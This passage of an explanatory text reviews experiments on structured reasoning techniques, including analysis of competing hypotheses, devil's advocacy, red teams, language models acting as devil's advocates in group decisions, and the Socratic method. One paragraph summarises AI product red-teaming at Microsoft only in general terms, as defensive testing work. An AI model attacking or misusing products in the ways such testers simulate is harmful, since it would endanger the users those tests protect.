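Step 6 overlaps with a technique called the key assumptions check, in which analysts list the assumptions behind their conclusion and ask why they believe each one and what would follow if it were false. The engineer assumed that the self-check was up to date. If it was not, the disk's 0.05 becomes 1, which puts the disk ahead of the update, 1 to 0.64. Assumptions about sources can matter just as much. Part of the case for invading Iraq came from an informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up a story about working as a chemical engineer for an Iraqi biological weapons programme.

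### Effects on bias

Experiments on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) have measured confirmation bias, coherence (whether people's probabilities obey the rules of probability) and accuracy (whether their conclusions are right). A technique could improve results on one of these measures without changing the others.

To study bias, Cheikes and colleagues asked 24 employees of a research company to explain a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. (Their report appeared again in a journal in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author.) The possible explanations were a crewman ramming the gunpowder in too hard, a spark from static electricity, and a device planted by a sailor who wanted to kill himself and others. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four batches of 15. After each batch, they divided 100 points among the three explanations according to how likely each seemed. Half of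 them, chosen at random, took an ACH tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read, while the other half rated the evidence only at the end.

The experiment measured bias rather than accuracy, because nobody has established what caused the explosion. The measure of bias was the correlation between people's confidence in an explanation after one batch of evidence and how strongly they thought the next batch supported it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could easily be chance. People rarely misread evidence outright; only 14 of 984 ratings had the opposite sign from the experimenters' own. Instead, they gave too much weight to evidence for explanations they already favored, which is harder for them to notice.

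The results looked better for ACH among the 12 participants who had never worked as analysts. Their correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among the 12 who had been analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that was not significant. Beginners may well gain more from a procedure, but their comparison was between seven people and five. The significance test also treated the nine correlations from each group as if they came from different people, which overstates the strength of the result.

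In 2019 Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the British government teaches its analysts, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that, in her experiment, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. But the experiment had only about a 45 percent chance of detecting a moderate benefit, so it is better evidence against a large benefit than against a moderate one.

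Sometimes participants show no bias for ACH to remove. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and let them ask six questions from a list of 24, half about incriminating information and half about exonerating information. Some students had learned about ACH, and the rest had received general information about biases. Both groups preferred the exonerating questions and rated the exonerating evidence as more important. The students also failed to apply ACH properly, and only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

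Professional analysts may need less correcting than Heuer supposed. When 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets judged a set of ready-made matrices, 66 percent weighed the evidence for and against each explanation. Another 19 percent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 percent relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. Nearly all of those who weighed both kinds changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did, and that group had just nine people.

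The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. In another experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university saw the same evidence in one of three formats. A slight majority of those who saw the explanations in columns, as in ACH, chose the answer that people reach by looking only at supporting evidence. So did a majority of those who read the evidence as plain text. Most of those who saw the explanations in rows avoided that answer, possibly because people reading across a row see all the evidence about one explanation together.

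Bias also depends on who does the analysis. *The CACHE study* (2008) had students use a web-based version of ACH, either alone or in groups of three. Bias fell among people working alone and in groups whose members started with different views, but it grew in groups whose members agreed from the start, even though they filled in a matrix together. Everyone used ACH, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helped.

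### Coherence and accuracy

Mandel and colleagues asked 50 British intelligence analysts to judge how likely a captured man was to belong to each of four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the local population. The analysts learned how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language, and which of them the man had, so the correct probabilities could be calculated. Half the analysts, chosen at random, took a half-day course in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) beforehand and had to use the method. The others worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

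Dhami and colleagues analysed the written work of the same 50 people, so the two papers report a single experiment. The table combines their results.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Took account of which items were diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on key assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
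| Total of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Average error in each probability | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Picked the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH changed how people worked. The group that used it was also much better at judging which characteristics were useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But their conclusions were no better than the other group's. Within the ACH group, people who judged usefulness well were not noticeably more accurate than the rest, whereas in the other group they were.

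The differences in total probability and average error favour the analysts without ACH, but either could be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted everyone's four probabilities to add up to 1, the gap in accuracy almost disappeared. So the results don't show that ACH made people worse at the problem. It seems mainly to have led them to give every tribe too high a probability. Random answers would have had an average error of 0.33, which suggests that both groups found the problem very hard.

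The population shares make the problem hard. Multiplying the probabilities of the 12 observations for each tribe shows that the evidence fits the Acanda best. If the tribes were equally large, the man would have a 36 percent chance of being Acanda and a 33 percent chance of being Conda. But only one person in 20 is Acanda. With the shares included, the Conda come first with 46 percent, followed by the Dengo with 31, the Bango with 15 and the Acanda with 8. An analyst who reads the evidence perfectly but forgets the shares will therefore choose the least likely tribe, so a technique with no step for prior probabilities is poorly suited to this problem.

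Supporters of ACH can fairly object that real intelligence problems do not come with exact percentages. The researchers reply that real problems are harder, and that they see no reason ACH should help with those if it does not help with an easy one. That reply is only partly convincing, because the analysts already had all four explanations and all the evidence. The experiment therefore could not show whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would have missed, which is the purpose of step 1.

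Karvetski and Mandel used more realistic evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with different reliability ratings. Participants first said what probability they attached to each of these terms, so the researchers could calculate what each person should conclude from their own probabilities.

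The ACH group came no closer to those conclusions than the group without it. In both groups, the probabilities that a suspect was a gang member and that he was a street artist added up to more than 1. The cases came in mirror-image pairs, with the same evidence pointing the opposite way, so each answer in one case had a match in the other. Matching answers differed by an average of 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without, a gap on the edge of statistical significance. People using ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence. Informants they considered no better than a coin toss still affected their ratings about a third as much as perfectly reliable ones.

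The studies disagree about how ACH affects coherence. Karvetski and Mandel found that ACH made no difference to whether probabilities added up correctly. They report that in their earlier experiment with Daniel Irwin, people's probabilities became less coherent after they used ACH. People in that experiment also tended to count two perfectly correlated items as separate evidence. This would be a serious fault in practice, where several reports may come from one source.

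The most favourable result on accuracy comes from a 1999 study by Robert Folker. According to Cheikes and colleagues, it found that ACH helped intelligence analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another. A 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart concluded that ACH was effective and had a highly credible evidence base. Mandel and colleagues reject this conclusion, rightly, judging by the experiments described here. However, Mandel is an author of most of the work on coherence and accuracy, and more tests by other researchers would strengthen the case against ACH.

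Simple arithmetic improved the 50 analysts' answers much more. Adjusting each person's probabilities to add up to 1 cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, and averaging all 50 adjusted answers cut it to 0.09. Averaging random answers also reduces this kind of error, so some of the gain from averaging is less impressive than it looks. But averaging also ranked the tribes more accurately, which it could not do for random answers.

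### The matrix as a record

Even if ACH does not improve conclusions, it may help other people check them. Heuer recommended it especially for controversial questions, where analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered and how they reached their judgement. A reader who disagrees can point to a particular cell of the matrix.

The trail is useful only if the analyst followed it. Dhami and colleagues found that 16 of the 25 ACH analysts reached final conclusions that matched their own revised matrices. The other nine reached conclusions that did not follow from the reasoning they had written down. Only one of the 25 applied the scoring rule consistently to every item. Although they were trained to rank the explanations by inconsistent evidence alone, 19 also added up the consistent evidence. That was probably more sensible, but an auditor who assumed they had followed the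 official rule would misunderstand the result.

In the group without ACH, the researchers could check the reasoning of 16 analysts, and all 16 had reached conclusions that matched it. The other nine had not left enough to check. The researchers could check everyone in the ACH group, and they used the matrices to find the nine mismatches there. The comparison therefore doesn't clearly favour working without the matrix, and it gives Heuer's defence some support. The experiments here did not test that defence directly. A direct test would give a second analyst the same conclusions with and without a matrix and count the mistakes found.

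### Language models using the technique

A language model can fill in a large matrix, and ordinary software could do the multiplication, but it is still unclear whether the result would be better. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases, which they made by removing the conclusions from documents such as research papers and accident reports. The models had to propose explanations worth investigating, once directly and once with a library of 12 structured techniques to choose from, including ACH. Another model then compared the proposals in pairs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into ratings.

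The techniques raised the rating of one model, Kimi K2.5, by 88 points and lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6 by nearly 60. Without the techniques, about 360 points separated the best and worst models. Weak models were not noticeably more likely to gain than strong ones. The techniques seem to have done harm partly by narrowing the list of explanations too far, which is the opposite of what Heuer intended.

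This is not a sound test of ACH itself, because the main results combine its effect with those of the other 11 techniques. The ratings also measure how good a set of explanations looked to a judge, so they don't show whether a model that uses ACH is more likely to settle on the true explanation.

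## Appointing someone to argue or act against a plan

In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, an analyst looks for evidence against her own favourite explanation. A group can assign this job to someone else. A devil's advocate argues against a proposal that the others support. A red team acts as an opponent and tries to make the plan fail.

Suppose the online shop plans to replace its payment system before Christmas. A devil's advocate might argue that the schedule leaves no time to fix mistakes, and that the savings depend on a discount the supplier has never confirmed. A red team would take a test copy of the new system and try to get goods without paying. If the team succeeds, it has shown that the system has a fault, whereas someone still has to check whether the advocate's arguments are right. But the advocate can start while the plan is only a few pages long, and a red team needs a system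 to attack, or at least a good simulation of one.

The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who has studied dissent for decades, tells its history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). One official argued for the candidate, and the devil's advocate might reply that all the reported miracles were frauds. The Church ended the traditional post in 1983, when it simplified the procedure. Later, when it was considering Mother Teresa, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens to argue against her. He had already called her a fraud, so he was arguing his own view rather than an assigned one. The Church heard him and decided that his argument was irrelevant.

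Red teams get their name from American war games of the Cold War, in which a red team played the Soviet side and a blue team played the United States. The US Army opened a school for red teamers at Fort Leavenworth in 2004, after the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq.

### Setting up the two roles

The table gives a typical arrangement for each role, though organisations vary it a good deal.

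| | Devil's advocate | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | One member of the group, or half of it | People outside the planning staff who know how the opponent works |
| What they see | The whole proposal, with its assumptions and evidence | Often only what the opponent could find out |
| Whom they report to | The group that wrote the proposal | Someone who can order the planners to change the plan |
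| What has to happen next | The group answers each criticism or revises the proposal | The decision-maker orders a repair, accepts the risk, or shows that the finding is wrong |

In the version of devil's advocacy that management researchers have tested most, the group splits in two. One half writes down its recommendation and the assumptions behind it. The other half writes a critique but doesn't have to offer an alternative. The first half then revises its proposal, and the two halves repeat the critique and revision until both can accept the result. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, the critics must build a rival plan on opposite assumptions.

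A red team's access affects which mistakes it makes. A team with full access to the shop's program will find more faults, but it may report some that no thief could discover. A team that works only from outside will report fewer of those but miss more real faults.

It matters whom a red team reports to, because planners have an interest in a favourable result. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in a 2003 report on red teaming that a team can lose its independence, or can end up so far from the decision that people treat it as a critic on the sidelines. In its 2013 guide to red teaming, the British Ministry of Defence tells commanders to plan for the red team from the start. A team that arrives when the plan is finished can mostly only point out problems the planners no longer have time to fix.

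### Devil's advocacy compared with consensus

In 1986 the management researchers Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus, in which members talk until they agree. Groups that used either kind of structured argument made better recommendations and stated better assumptions than the consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decision more readily and were more eager to work together again.

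Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, ran a similar comparison with fast-rising middle managers. Both kinds of structured argument again beat consensus, with no difference between them. Managers who used them reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but accepted the final decision less. With all three methods, managers made better and faster decisions as they gained experience. They also reacted more favourably to the process, so some of the discomfort may wear off.

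The advantage over consensus seems to come partly from making better use of what individual members know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's recommendation with those its members had made alone. Groups using structured argument did significantly better than the average of their members, and consensus groups did not. Beating the average is a fairly low bar. If four members' own plans deserve scores of 4, 5, 6 and 9, a group that scores 7 beats their average of 6 but would have done better to adopt the best member's plan.

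Most of these experiments use business cases with no single right answer, so "better" means that judges rated the recommendation more highly. A hidden-profile task gives a firmer measure because it has a best option, which a group can identify only by pooling the different facts its members were given. According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions on such a task than teams that discussed it freely. The teams with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out.

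Researchers argued through the 1980s about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, pooled the numerical results of the disputed studies and came to different conclusions from an earlier reviewer who had read them one by one. In a 1990 meta-analysis, he found that devil's advocacy did better than the "expert" approach, in which an adviser presents a plan and nobody criticises it. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, ran an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better one than groups that used dialectical inquiry or relied on an expert.

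Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry over fifty years. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry. Most of the experiments used students, and most of the field studies involved working managers with a leader in charge, so the results may differ because of the people or the setting. The experiments deserve more weight on whether a technique causes better decisions, because a company that uses one can't be compared with an identical company that didn't.

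### Assigned and sincere dissent

Nemeth doubted that a group could get the benefits of disagreement by asking someone to pretend to disagree. In the first of two studies published in 2001, groups of four sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone initially favored an amount below $150,000.

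Each participant read what seemed to be the others' arguments, but Nemeth's team had written them all in advance. Two of the others always agreed with the participant. The third agreed too, argued sincerely for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used the same words. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

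People who had faced the sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of the low award they had started with. Nemeth concludes that they were convincing themselves they had been right.

This is the main evidence that devil's advocacy can strengthen a group's first view, but it is a little weaker than it sounds. According to Nemeth, people who faced an advocate had more thoughts supporting their own side than people who faced a sincere dissenter. Showing that an advocate makes people more entrenched than they would otherwise have been requires a comparison with people who faced no dissent. Still, a chairman who appoints an advocate hopes for balanced thinking, and the participants' thinking was not balanced.

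To test whether the advocate failed because nobody knew what she really thought, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tried three kinds of advocate. The group did not know the first one's opinion, but knew that the second disagreed with what she was arguing and that the third believed it. In every condition, an accomplice of the researchers played the dissenter from the same script over eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. The participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could.

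Groups produced more solutions, and more creative ones, after sincere dissent than after any kind of devil's advocacy. What the advocate believed, and whether the group knew it, made no difference. Even the advocate who openly agreed with her script did no better than the other two advocates, although she differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to play the part.

### Why a sincere objection counts for more

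We should expect some of this gap even from reasonable listeners. Suppose a colleague speaks up against 60 percent of bad plans and 20 percent of good ones. Her objection is one third as likely if the plan is good as if it is bad (a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.6). Someone who was 70 percent sure the plan was good should drop to 44 percent on learning that she objects, before hearing her reasons. An appointed advocate objects to every plan, good or bad, so the fact that he objects has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only his reasons can count as evidence.

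But this can't explain the case of the advocate whom everyone knew to be sincere, because her opposition was as informative as the ordinary dissenter's. Nemeth's explanation is that people see no point in trying to change the mind of someone who is playing a part, so they don't argue seriously and don't have to examine their own position. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that assigning the role removed the effect, not why it did.

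In an actual meeting, the advocate may also argue less well. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, points out that appointed advocates lose nothing if the majority refutes them, so they often give up too easily. Nemeth's scripts removed this problem by keeping the arguments equal, but outside the laboratory it would add to the one she found.

These findings are consistent with the experiments in which devil's advocacy beat consensus. Schweiger and his colleagues compared devil's advocates with no organised criticism, while Nemeth compared them with real opponents, and a technique can be better than nothing but worse than the thing it imitates. The critics in Schweiger's experiments also wrote a full critique that the planners had to answer, while Nemeth's advocate typed comments that the others were free to ignore. Listing thoughts or solutions is also different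 from making a decision, since people who think of more solutions don't necessarily choose a better one.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared real and assigned dissent in an experiment with 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. In each group of three, the members either all favoured the same option or were split two to one. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured how strongly each group preferred information that supported its favourite option. A real split reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. The groups' confidence was an important part of the mechanism, presumably because a group that is less sure of its choice has more reason to look for evidence against it.

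A real dissenter can be useful even when wrong. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which 135 groups of three each chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever chose the right one. Groups that disagreed at the start chose the right one significantly more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong.

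Assigned and real dissent may also work well together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups divide money between two alternatives several times, to see whether they would keep backing a losing one. Groups with both a real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less prone to do so, perhaps because members who already had doubts felt the formal role gave them permission to press them.

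So a chairman should first find out whether anyone disagrees, for example by having people write down their preferences before the discussion, and ask that person to speak. If nobody disagrees, an appointed advocate is probably still better than no criticism, provided the group has to answer the advocate's objections. Nemeth, interviewed by Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, describes a more demanding substitute. Once the investment firm Finchwood Capital has decided to buy a stock, its staff spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, and then have to defend what they wrote. Nemeth considers this about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. She may be right, but her example is one firm, and it doesn't show how the same investments would have turned out without the memos.

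### Red teams in practice

The best-known case of an organisation setting aside its red team's result is Millennium Challenge, a 2002 US war game that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red side, which represented an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the blue side could not intercept them, and he struck first, attacking the blue fleet with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

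The controllers refloated the fleet, continued the exercise and began to restrict what the red side could do. Van Riper gave up his command in protest. The organisers announced that the exercise had supported their main ideas about future warfare, but they later conceded in their own report that they had constrained the red side until the ending was scripted.

Restarting the game was reasonable. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that if it had ended on the first day, the blue side would have had nothing to do for the other thirteen. Somebody also has to check a simulated sinking before counting it against the plan, since the computer may have modelled the ships' defences badly. The restrictions are much harder to defend. If the controllers make sure that blue wins, its victory is no evidence for its plan, because it would have won with a bad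 plan too.

Taking the findings seriously doesn't guarantee a repair either. In 2015, inspectors from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. The department replaced the acting head of the screening agency and ordered new training and further tests. When inspectors tried again in 2017, they succeeded around 80 percent of the time, according to news reports.

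Official handbooks also use "red team" for people who review a judgement without acting as an opponent, and such a team can be further from the truth than the people whose judgement it reviews. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan in 2011, American officials had a separate team re-examine the evidence that he was living there. Some CIA analysts put the probability as high as 95 percent, while the review team's estimates went as low as 40 percent. President Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. A single outcome cannot show that 40 percent was a poor estimate given the evidence available. If the house had been empty, the raid would now be a well-known example of officials ignoring a red team.

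Nearly all the evidence on red teaming consists of cases like these, and people retell the warnings that came before a disaster and forget the ones that came to nothing. A case report can prove that a particular weakness existed, as when someone got a mock bomb through the checkpoint, and it can show where a finding failed to reach the people making the decision. It can't establish how often red teams invent problems, how many real ones they miss, or whether organisations that use them fail less often than similar ones that don't. Establishing that would require a trial that assigned red teams to some plans at random and followed all the plans to the end, and the handbooks aren't based on any such trial.

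Companies that build AI products now use red teams too. The testers act like someone trying to misuse the product, or like an ordinary user who might come to harm, and report what goes wrong. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe this work at Microsoft in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They distinguish it from benchmarking, in which developers put the same questions to every model and compare the scores. A red team looks for new kinds of failure in a particular product, given how people will use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend automating some of the attacks so that more can be tested, but they still want people to judge which results are harmful. They also say that the work is never finished. The number of failures a team reports therefore depends partly on its skill and how long it looked, so a short list may not mean that the product is safe.

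### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model has no standing in the group to lose, so using one as devil's advocate could spare a person that risk. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) hoped the model would also be more convincing than a person playing a role. However, it argued whichever side it was told to, so its dissent was also assigned.

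The researchers formed 120 groups, mostly of three people, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a forecast from a statistical program. In testing, the program was right for about two thirds of defendants, but for only 48 percent of Black defendants with relatively few earlier offences, whom the researchers had left out of the data used to build it. In four of the five conditions, a language model (GPT-3.5) challenged either the program's forecast or the group's first majority view, and did so either once at the start or throughout the discussion.

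Only one of the four designs produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy. Groups whose model kept challenging the program did 0.135 standard deviations better than groups without an advocate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.269. The gain is small, and the interval barely excludes zero. With four designs to compare, the chance that at least one would look significant by luck alone is up to about 19 percent.

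The improvement was also mainly for the kinds of defendant the program had been trained on. No design reliably stopped groups from accepting the program's wrong forecasts, though that is the purpose of an advocate against it. Challenging the group's majority, the traditional job of a devil's advocate, had no significant effect on accuracy.

The people in the most accurate condition rated their own performance lowest, and found their teammates' information less useful than people without an advocate did. Participants were also irritated, partly because the model repeated itself and asked for facts that nobody had, and one suggested ignoring it. If a good advocate makes people feel that they are doing badly, asking them whether it helped is a poor way to evaluate it.

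*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which disagreeing is risky. The researchers put 96 people in Korea into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one, and the juniors believed that the seniors would decide part of their pay. Each group made one decision on its own and one with GPT-4o, which offered a counterargument after every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

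| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No model | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

The juniors liked having a model that argued against the seniors. One said it made them feel less like the only person who stood out. Yet the private channel, which the researchers had designed to protect juniors, left them feeling less safe to disagree (the second row) and more excluded. The interviews suggest this was because seniors took the relayed messages for the software's own opinions and ignored them, so the juniors watched the group dismiss their ideas without being able to defend them. This is much like the problem in Nemeth's research, because the group discounted sincere objections that looked like assigned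 ones.

Each half had only 12 juniors, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had already reported an experiment with counterarguments alone, but the juniors' scores in the two papers match, so it appears to be the same 12 groups and not a second confirmation. Neither paper can show whether the decisions improved, because the tasks had no right answer. Over the whole experiment, the final choice matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time.

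Two larger experiments used hidden-profile tasks, which do have a right answer, and got different results. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event. People shared more information when a language model encouraged them to contribute, but neither the model nor a human facilitator significantly changed the decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose among candidates for a university post. Without a model, 15 of 46 groups (33 percent) agreed on the right candidate. With a model that wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 did (57 percent), and the figure was the same when the model wrote to each member privately.

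The model in the second experiment, GPT-5, did not know the facts about the candidates, so it could not have known which was best. Whenever someone posted a message, the model scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate because the group was agreeing too fast. It sent the highest-scoring response if the score was above 70.

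The devil's advocate may not be the reason the results differed. The model in Alsobay's experiment did not play that part, but the experiments also differed in the task, the size of the groups and the language model, and nearly everyone in the later one received summaries as well. Córdova and his colleagues had also arranged the facts so that each member's information favoured a different candidate, so their groups had grounds for real disagreement from the start. Greitemeyer and his colleagues found an advocate useful in that condition.

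The measure of success raises another doubt. A group was counted as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a model were much more likely to vote unanimously overall. They also sent about 60 percent more messages agreeing on a choice. Some of the gain may therefore have come from helping members agree once one of them had worked out the answer, which is nearly the opposite of a devil's advocate's job. Repeating the experiment with the summaries and prompts but without the counterarguments would show how much the counterarguments contributed.

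## Questioning the claimant and the customer

Socrates, as Plato portrays him, asked the person who had made a claim what else they believed, then built the case against the claim from the answers. Unlike a devil's advocate, he seldom brought arguments of his own. Advisers to new companies similarly teach founders to question possible customers so that the answers can show the business to be a mistake.

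### The Socratic refutation

The Greek name for Socrates' method is *elenchus*, which Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socratic elenchus, or refutation* translates as "putting to the test" or "refutation". Most modern discussion of it starts from an article that the philosopher Gregory Vlastos published in 1983. Citizendium's *Elenchus* gives his account in four steps:

1. Someone asserts a thesis that Socrates thinks is false.
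2. Socrates gets the person to agree to some further premises.
3. He argues, and the person agrees, that these premises imply that the thesis is false.
4. He claims to have shown that the thesis is false.

The example there comes from Plato's *Laches*, in which Socrates questions the general Laches about courage. Laches proposes that courage is endurance of the soul. When Socrates questions him further, he agrees that courage is a fine thing, and that endurance with ignorance is harmful and so not fine. But if all endurance were courage, ignorant endurance would be courage too, and therefore fine, which Laches has just denied.

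According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the method, Socrates does not usually argue for the premises. He doesn't need to convince Laches of what Laches already believes. The method works only if people say what they think. Someone who defends a thesis just for the sake of argument can drop it, or deny any premise, without changing his mind about anything.

### Which belief is false

The fourth step does not follow from the other three, because Socrates has shown only that the thesis and the premises cannot all be true. Duhem made the same point about failed predictions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Does Socrates Have a Method?* reports that Vlastos was puzzled that both speakers give up the original claim when it has only been shown to conflict with other things the person said.

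A little later in the *Laches*, one of the premises comes into doubt. Laches has narrowed his definition to wise endurance. Socrates describes a soldier who holds his ground because he has worked out that help is coming and that he has more men and a better position, and another in the opposing camp who holds out against him. Laches thinks the second man is braver, although his endurance is more foolish. If so, foolish endurance can be courage, yet Laches lost his first definition partly because he denied that foolish endurance is fine.

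Vlastos answered that Socrates relied on two assumptions. One is that anybody who holds a false moral belief also holds true beliefs that imply that it is false. The other is that Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent. If one of his moral beliefs were false, then by the first assumption he would also hold true beliefs that contradict it, which the second assumption rules out. All his moral beliefs must therefore be true. He believes the premises he uses, so they are true, and the thesis that conflicts with them is false.

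The reasoning is valid, but the assumptions are hard to accept. A person's moral beliefs might be consistent and still wrong. And Socrates' evidence that his own beliefs were consistent was that nobody had caught him in a contradiction, so its strength depends on how skilled his questioners were. *Socratic philosophizing* (2020) reports that after criticism from Richard Kraut, Vlastos conceded that his account of the elenchus was true of only one dialogue, the *Gorgias*, and gave up the view that Socrates had a single method.

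Another critic, Hugh Benson, denied that there was a problem to solve. On his reading, a refutation shows only that a person's beliefs conflict, and so that he lacks the knowledge he claimed. This fits Socrates' trial, where he questions Meletus, one of his accusers. Meletus says that Socrates believes in no gods, but he also charges him with believing in spirits, which he agrees are either gods or the children of gods. The contradiction shows that Meletus has not thought his accusation through, but not which half of it is false. Benson's reading fits the *Gorgias* less well, because Socrates says there that arguments of iron and adamant hold his conclusions in place, which sounds like a claim to have proved them.

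Benson's is the safer view for a reviewer to take, since an author who contradicts himself has certainly made a mistake somewhere. The reviewer can often go further and say where the mistake probably is. Suppose Laches was initially 60 percent sure of his definition, 95 percent sure that courage is always fine and 90 percent sure that ignorant endurance is not, and that these beliefs were independent. The probability that all three were true was 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.513. Once Socrates has ruled that out, the probability of the definition is

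0.6 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.513) = 0.18.

The same calculation gives 0.90 for the belief that courage is fine and 0.79 for the belief about ignorant endurance. All three beliefs have become less likely, and the probability of the definition has fallen most because Laches was least sure of it. If he had been surer of the definition than of the premises, he could reasonably have kept it and given up a premise.

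### Questions that customers can't answer politely

Socrates' companions had said something in public and generally wanted to defend it. A founder describing her new product has a different problem. Most people will agree with her, because agreeing is easy and ends the conversation pleasantly.

The entrepreneur Steve Blank made interviews part of a method he called customer development, in which founders treat their business plan as a list of guesses and check them with customers before spending much on building the product. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *The Mom Test*, describes how Blank divided the work into three meetings, the first about the customer's problem, the second about the proposed solution and the third to sell the product. Leaving the product out of the first meeting makes it harder for the founder to steer the answers. Fitzpatrick keeps the separation but turns the first meeting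 into a casual chat, because a one-hour meeting took him about four hours, including arranging it, travelling and reviewing his notes.

His title refers to a mother who will say kind things about any idea her son has. In his example, the son wants to sell a cookbook app for the iPad at $40. He asks whether she likes her iPad and whether she would ever buy such an app, then lists its features until she says that it sounds amazing. In a better version, he doesn't mention the app. He asks where the new cookbooks on her shelf came from, and learns that they tend to be Christmas presents and that one of them is still unopened. He also learns that the last cookbook she bought for herself was a vegan one, three months ago, because his father was trying to eat more healthily. The son now has reason to doubt that experienced cooks want another general cookbook, and some reason to think that they might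 buy a specialised one.

The founder first has to name the belief that the business depends on. Fitzpatrick suggests imagining that the company has failed and asking why. He also wants every conversation to include at least one question whose answer could destroy the business as the founder now imagines it. He admits he once avoided such a question himself. One of his companies was unsure of its legal position on the ownership of some content, but he never asked to speak to an important customer's lawyers. He says this cost at least half a million dollars.

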